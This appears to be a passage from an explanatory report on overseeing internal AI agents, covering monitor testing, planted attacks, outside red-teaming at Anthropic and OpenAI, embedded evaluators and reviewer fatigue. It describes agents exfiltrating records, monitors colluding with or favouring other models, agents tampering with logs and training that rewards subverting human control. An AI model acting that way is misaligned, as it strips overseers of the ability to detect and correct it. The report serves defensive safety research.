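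Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers for each coder, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. A group chat helped only some models.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and to make one coder the safety lead, with the authority to change any file. The lead restored the missing tests and fixes. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made their decisions more cautious. Together, the two measures brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. On the news task, they closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6. A similar combination worked best when teams of Claude Opus 4.1 wrote business proposals,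 some of them for ethically dubious clients.

The experiments covered only Claude models, and the agents were building systems rather than monitoring other agents. Still, a company that splits a long run among several monitors could easily create the same problem. A sensible arrangement to test would be to make one monitor responsible for the whole run, with the power to pause it.

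## Checking the monitors, and the part left to people

A company that gives a monitor the power to pause a run needs evidence that the monitor works. It could have a second model check the monitor's verdicts, but then it would need a reason to trust the second model. A third model would need checking too, and so on, a pattern philosophers call a regress. Because models share errors, each new layer may also add less than the last.

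The company can interrupt the regress by testing the monitor on cases whose correct verdict it already knows. For example, testers could write a transcript in which an agent sends customers' records to an outside address, then check whether the monitor flags it. Someone still has to judge whether real misbehaviour would look like this transcript.

Mechanical checks can also interrupt the regress. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes an "independent verifier" for the closed environments in which companies test agents. Suppose a network control should block all connections to the public internet. To check whether the control stopped a given test connection, the verifier reads a separate record of network traffic that neither the agents nor the control can change. The verifier doesn't need to understand the agent's task, so a very capable agent is no harder to check in this respect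 than a weak one. Lu adds that this advantage doesn't apply to every safety property. For example, a network record can't show whether an agent's research summary is honest.

### Why a monitor needs retesting

A monitor is an AI model with an instruction and software around it, so its test results go out of date for the same reasons as an agent's. The developer may update the model, an engineer may shorten the instruction to save money, or new serving software may cut off the end of long transcripts. The results also depend on the agents it monitors. If a company switches to an agent that writes down less of its reasoning, an unchanged monitor may catch less. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

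Lu's verifier repeats its check whenever the environment changes in a way that could affect the control. A company could likewise retest its monitors after any change to the agent, the monitor or the type of work.

Some failures happen without a known change. A monitor that has stopped receiving transcripts raises no flags, which looks the same as a week of good behaviour. The long gap in Anthropic's classifiers shows that such a fault can last for months. A company can detect this kind of fault by planting five bad transcripts every day. If a working monitor catches 80% of them, and its misses are independent, it will miss all five only about once in 3,000 days (0.2⁵ = 0.00032), so five misses in a day almost certainly mean that something has broken. A gradual decline is harder to detect. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, a company needs about 290 planted cases in each round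 to detect a fall from 80% to 70%.

### Agreement with staff reports

OpenAI said in March that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported. This doesn't establish a catch rate of 100%, because people mostly report the bad runs they notice, which aren't a random sample of all bad runs.

Suppose a company has 1,000 bad runs, 100 of them obvious and 900 subtle. The monitor catches all the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones, so its catch rate is 46%. Employees report 30 runs, all obvious. The monitor flagged all 30, although it missed more than half of the 1,000 bad runs.

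The number of reports matters too. Even if employees did report runs at random, ten reported runs that the monitor had also flagged would be consistent with a catch rate as low as 74%. Reports are more useful when the monitor did not flag the run, because each one identifies a definite miss.

### Five figures that companies could publish

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines monitoring that reviews actions after agents have taken them. GovAI, a research organisation, concludes that outsiders cannot assess how well this works at Anthropic or OpenAI, the only companies it knows of that have published anything about it. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a person, since later filters can discard a flagged transcript. GovAI recommends that companies report:

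- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of planted attacks that the system sends to human reviewers
- the share of those that the reviewers escalate
- the delay between an attack and its detection

Its fifth recommendation is to plant attacks that resemble those a misaligned model might attempt, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

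The first three figures multiply into an overall detection rate. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' output and plants 100 attacks in the monitored part. The monitor flags 95 of them, later filters discard 15, and reviewers escalate 60 of the remaining 80. The overall rate is

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54

This is far below the monitor's own 95% and is also uncertain. With 100 planted attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 62%, even if the company knows its coverage exactly.

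The multiplication also assumes that bad runs are equally common in monitored and unmonitored output. They may be more common in unmonitored output, because unusual setups are harder to connect to a monitor and less familiar to the people who run them. If the unmonitored tenth contained 30% of the bad runs, the overall rate would fall to 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). This is a good reason to report coverage separately for each type of deployment.

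Detection is only part of the delay in stopping an agent. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an incident that the company's monitoring flagged within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. Publishing only the time to detection for this incident would leave out more than nine tenths of the time the agent had before it was stopped, so it would make sense for companies to report the time to a response as well.

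Realism is the hardest of GovAI's recommendations to meet, because nobody has a large collection of real attacks by misaligned models to copy. Recorded incidents are the closest substitute, but they include only the attacks that somebody noticed. Asking outsiders to design some of the attacks reduces the risk that a company tests its monitor only on attacks its own staff thought of.

### Outside tests at Anthropic and OpenAI

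Outsiders have tested the monitoring at both companies. In March 2026 METR (2026) reported that its staff member David Rein had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. He found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The exercise also produced transcripts containing hidden attacks, which testers could reuse after the monitor changes.

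The later test, at OpenAI, ran from 21 July to 11 August. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that they had access to the company's code, the monitors' instructions and about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They found gaps in the monitoring as it stood in July 2026, gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a shorter account on 22 October.

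OpenAI has since added layers to the system and extended monitoring to training runs and evaluations. It now tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and uses red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard. The audits are useful because they could reveal misbehaviour unlike any past incident or simulated attack. OpenAI also said that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), but METR has not evaluated that statement.

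The findings were therefore three months old when they were published, and they describe a system that OpenAI had already begun to replace. They are good evidence that a capable company's own checks can miss problems that two outsiders find in three weeks, but readers can't infer much from them about how well OpenAI's monitoring works now.

### Evaluators who work inside the developer

One response to this delay is to embed outside evaluators in the company. In September 2026 several frontier AI companies committed to giving such evaluators access similar to employees'. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Such testing also leaves out the company's own procedures, such as how staff respond when a monitor flags something.

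Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific claims about safety, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. This makes it harder for a company to pass by answering only easy questions.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply the method to monitors. They propose six claims, beginning with coverage, capability and trust.

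The coverage claim is that monitors run in every internal deployment. A list of monitored deployments would be weak evidence for this, because the list would also omit any deployment the company had forgotten. Evaluators could instead compare how much text the company's servers generated with how much the monitors read, and then find out where any difference came from.

The capability claim is that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred. No company should wait for a real case, so the evidence has to come mainly from planted attacks. Attacks the developer has never seen test the monitors better, since the developer may have adjusted them to catch familiar ones. The evaluators should also follow each attack through to the human reviewer, as GovAI recommends.

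The trust claim, that the company can trust the monitors, is the hardest of the three to support because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Evaluators could test a monitor for self-preference, and have people and older models reread a sample of the runs it approved. Good results would make favouritism less likely, but a monitor that protected other models only in rare, high-stakes cases could still pass.

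Under the proposal, evaluators would also assess whether the company would disclose an incident appropriately. They could choose incidents from internal records and compare them with what the company told its board, regulators and the public. Monika_j and Hobbhahn deliberately leave out sandboxes and blocking, so a company could satisfy every claim and still detect an attack too late to prevent the damage.

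Apollo Research will test some of this in a four-month pilot at OpenAI, with six of its staff working inside the company (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what the evaluators could not check.

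GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would assess the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment.

Embedded evaluators add another layer of oversight that the public has to trust. They depend on the company for access, and may become reluctant to embarrass people they share an office with. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and other specialists, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. It also says that companies should embed several organisations and let them report their disagreements, and that evaluators should be protected from retaliation,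 including lawsuits and the loss of funding. These conditions make it easier for evaluators to publish unwelcome findings, though they can't guarantee that the findings are correct.

### How more review can make a system less safe

Most monitoring systems send serious cases to people, who can read only a limited amount. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents work faster than reviewers can follow, and notes that this can happen unnoticed, long before anything visibly fails.

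*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for a coding agent. One asks a person to approve five actions, and the other asks hundreds of times. The second guard produces the worse outcome despite involving more human review. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the person is tired and used to clicking "approve", so they approve a malicious action among the later requests.

A simple calculation shows how the best threshold can fall somewhere in the middle. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day and one person decides on everything the monitor flags. With very few requests, this person recognises 95% of the bad actions. The rate halves for every 300 requests added to the day's total, so with *n* requests it is

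0.95 × 2^(−*n*/300)

The monitor's scores follow the same bell curves as in the earlier example of stricter thresholds.

| Monitor's false-positive rate | Requests a day | Bad actions the monitor flags | Flagged bad actions the person recognises | Bad actions stopped |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 500 | 98% | 30% | 29% |
| 1% | 100 | 91.5% | 75% | 69% |
| 0.3% | 30 | 83% | 89% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 73% | 93% | 68% |
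| 0.01% | 1 | 49% | 95% | 46% |

The figure for how quickly this reviewer tires is invented, and a company would have to measure it for its own reviewers. But if reviewers tire at all, a monitor's catch rate is a poor guide to the right threshold. In this example, the reviewer stops the fewest bad actions when using the monitor that flags the most of them.

### Approval fatigue and fading skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on earlier research rather than a new experiment.

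Part of the paper's evidence concerns attention. A person using an agent has to get the job done while also judging whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate. The information needed to judge this is spread across plans, tool calls and reasoning that appear faster than anyone can read them, so people look for shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion when they see it before forming their own view.

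Skill fades more slowly. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues see early signs of this with AI, including weaker critical thinking and less ability to recognise abnormal cases. People who use an agent from the start in a new kind of work may never develop the skill.

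If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success in training, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then look even less closely, and their approvals would become even less informative.

The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's experiment with auto mode measured a falling rejection rate within single sessions. Much of the research on skill concerns other activities. One study, for example, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but writing essays is very different from reviewing transcripts. Most of the paper is also about users who oversee their own agents. A dedicated safety reviewer doesn't have to finish the agent's task and has less reason to approve a doubtful action. But the reviewer may see hundreds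 of false alarms for each real case, and attention fails in this kind of work.

### Remedies for tired reviewers

Several of the paper's remedies make people think before they approve. A reviewer might record a verdict before seeing the monitor's, or answer a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?" Agents could also submit a finished unit of work for review instead of asking for approval at every step, while software checks anything that doesn't need judgement.

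Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention. If a reviewer misses one, the company can respond with a break, a change of task or more training. Planted errors also make real cases seem more likely. If only one of the 50 flagged runs a reviewer reads each day is truly bad, the reviewer has little reason to expect the next one to matter. Adding five planted cases raises the share of bad runs from 2% to 11%, for about 10% more reading. The planted cases have to look real, or reviewers will learn to recognise them, much as models recognise tests.

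A company can also watch for reviewers who take less and less time but approve just as often. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know someone is timing them could just wait before clicking.

Breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts reduce fatigue directly, and regular practice without AI helps preserve skill. The paper also recommends separating roles, so that the person who approves an agent's work doesn't benefit from approving it. For example, an engineer with a deadline should not decide alone whether a suspicious run continues. Unlike warnings and explanations, these measures work even when a reviewer's judgement is already impaired.

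Some of the remedies are new proposals, and nobody has yet tested the whole set with people who oversee agents. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so a company under pressure to work faster may drop the remedies that interrupt people most.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that tired people don't read explanations closely and that the explanations can be wrong. They also reject the idea that better alignment will soon make oversight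 unnecessary, because this would require advances that nobody has demonstrated.

### Which decisions should stay with people

There is a strong case that people are the weakest part of oversight. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. People are also slow, get tired, and make errors that are hard to predict from day to day. On this view, a company should remove people from any decision that a monitor makes more accurately.

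The opposing view is that only people can end the regress. A monitor can apply a definition of misbehaviour, but a person has to choose that definition, based on what the company and its customers will accept and what the law allows. The same is true of deciding how many missed attacks to tolerate. If an AI system made these choices, a person would still have to decide whether to accept them.

The two views can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of work. The evidence against relying on people comes mostly from quick, repetitive approvals, and a good monitor should take over most of these. In Lu's design, people define the permissions, safety conditions and decision rules, then examine the findings, while software enforces the rules during the run. People should also decide whether to restart an agent after a serious incident and whether to widen its permissions. They should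 decide on irreversible actions too, provided there are few enough to consider each one properly.

People also need to judge some transcripts themselves. Each month, a company could have experienced reviewers read a small random sample, including runs that no monitor flagged, without seeing the monitor's scores. The reviewers would find misses that planted attacks don't cover, and the reading would help keep them in practice for a real incident. Two reviewers should judge each run separately, since people make mistakes too.

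This works only if reviewers see what really happened. Rein points out that AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from people, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. He does not expect developers to be able to rely on such evidence if agents can interfere with it. He therefore recommends that companies treat everything an agent writes as untrusted, and protect the software that records and displays transcripts as carefully as their most critical security systems.
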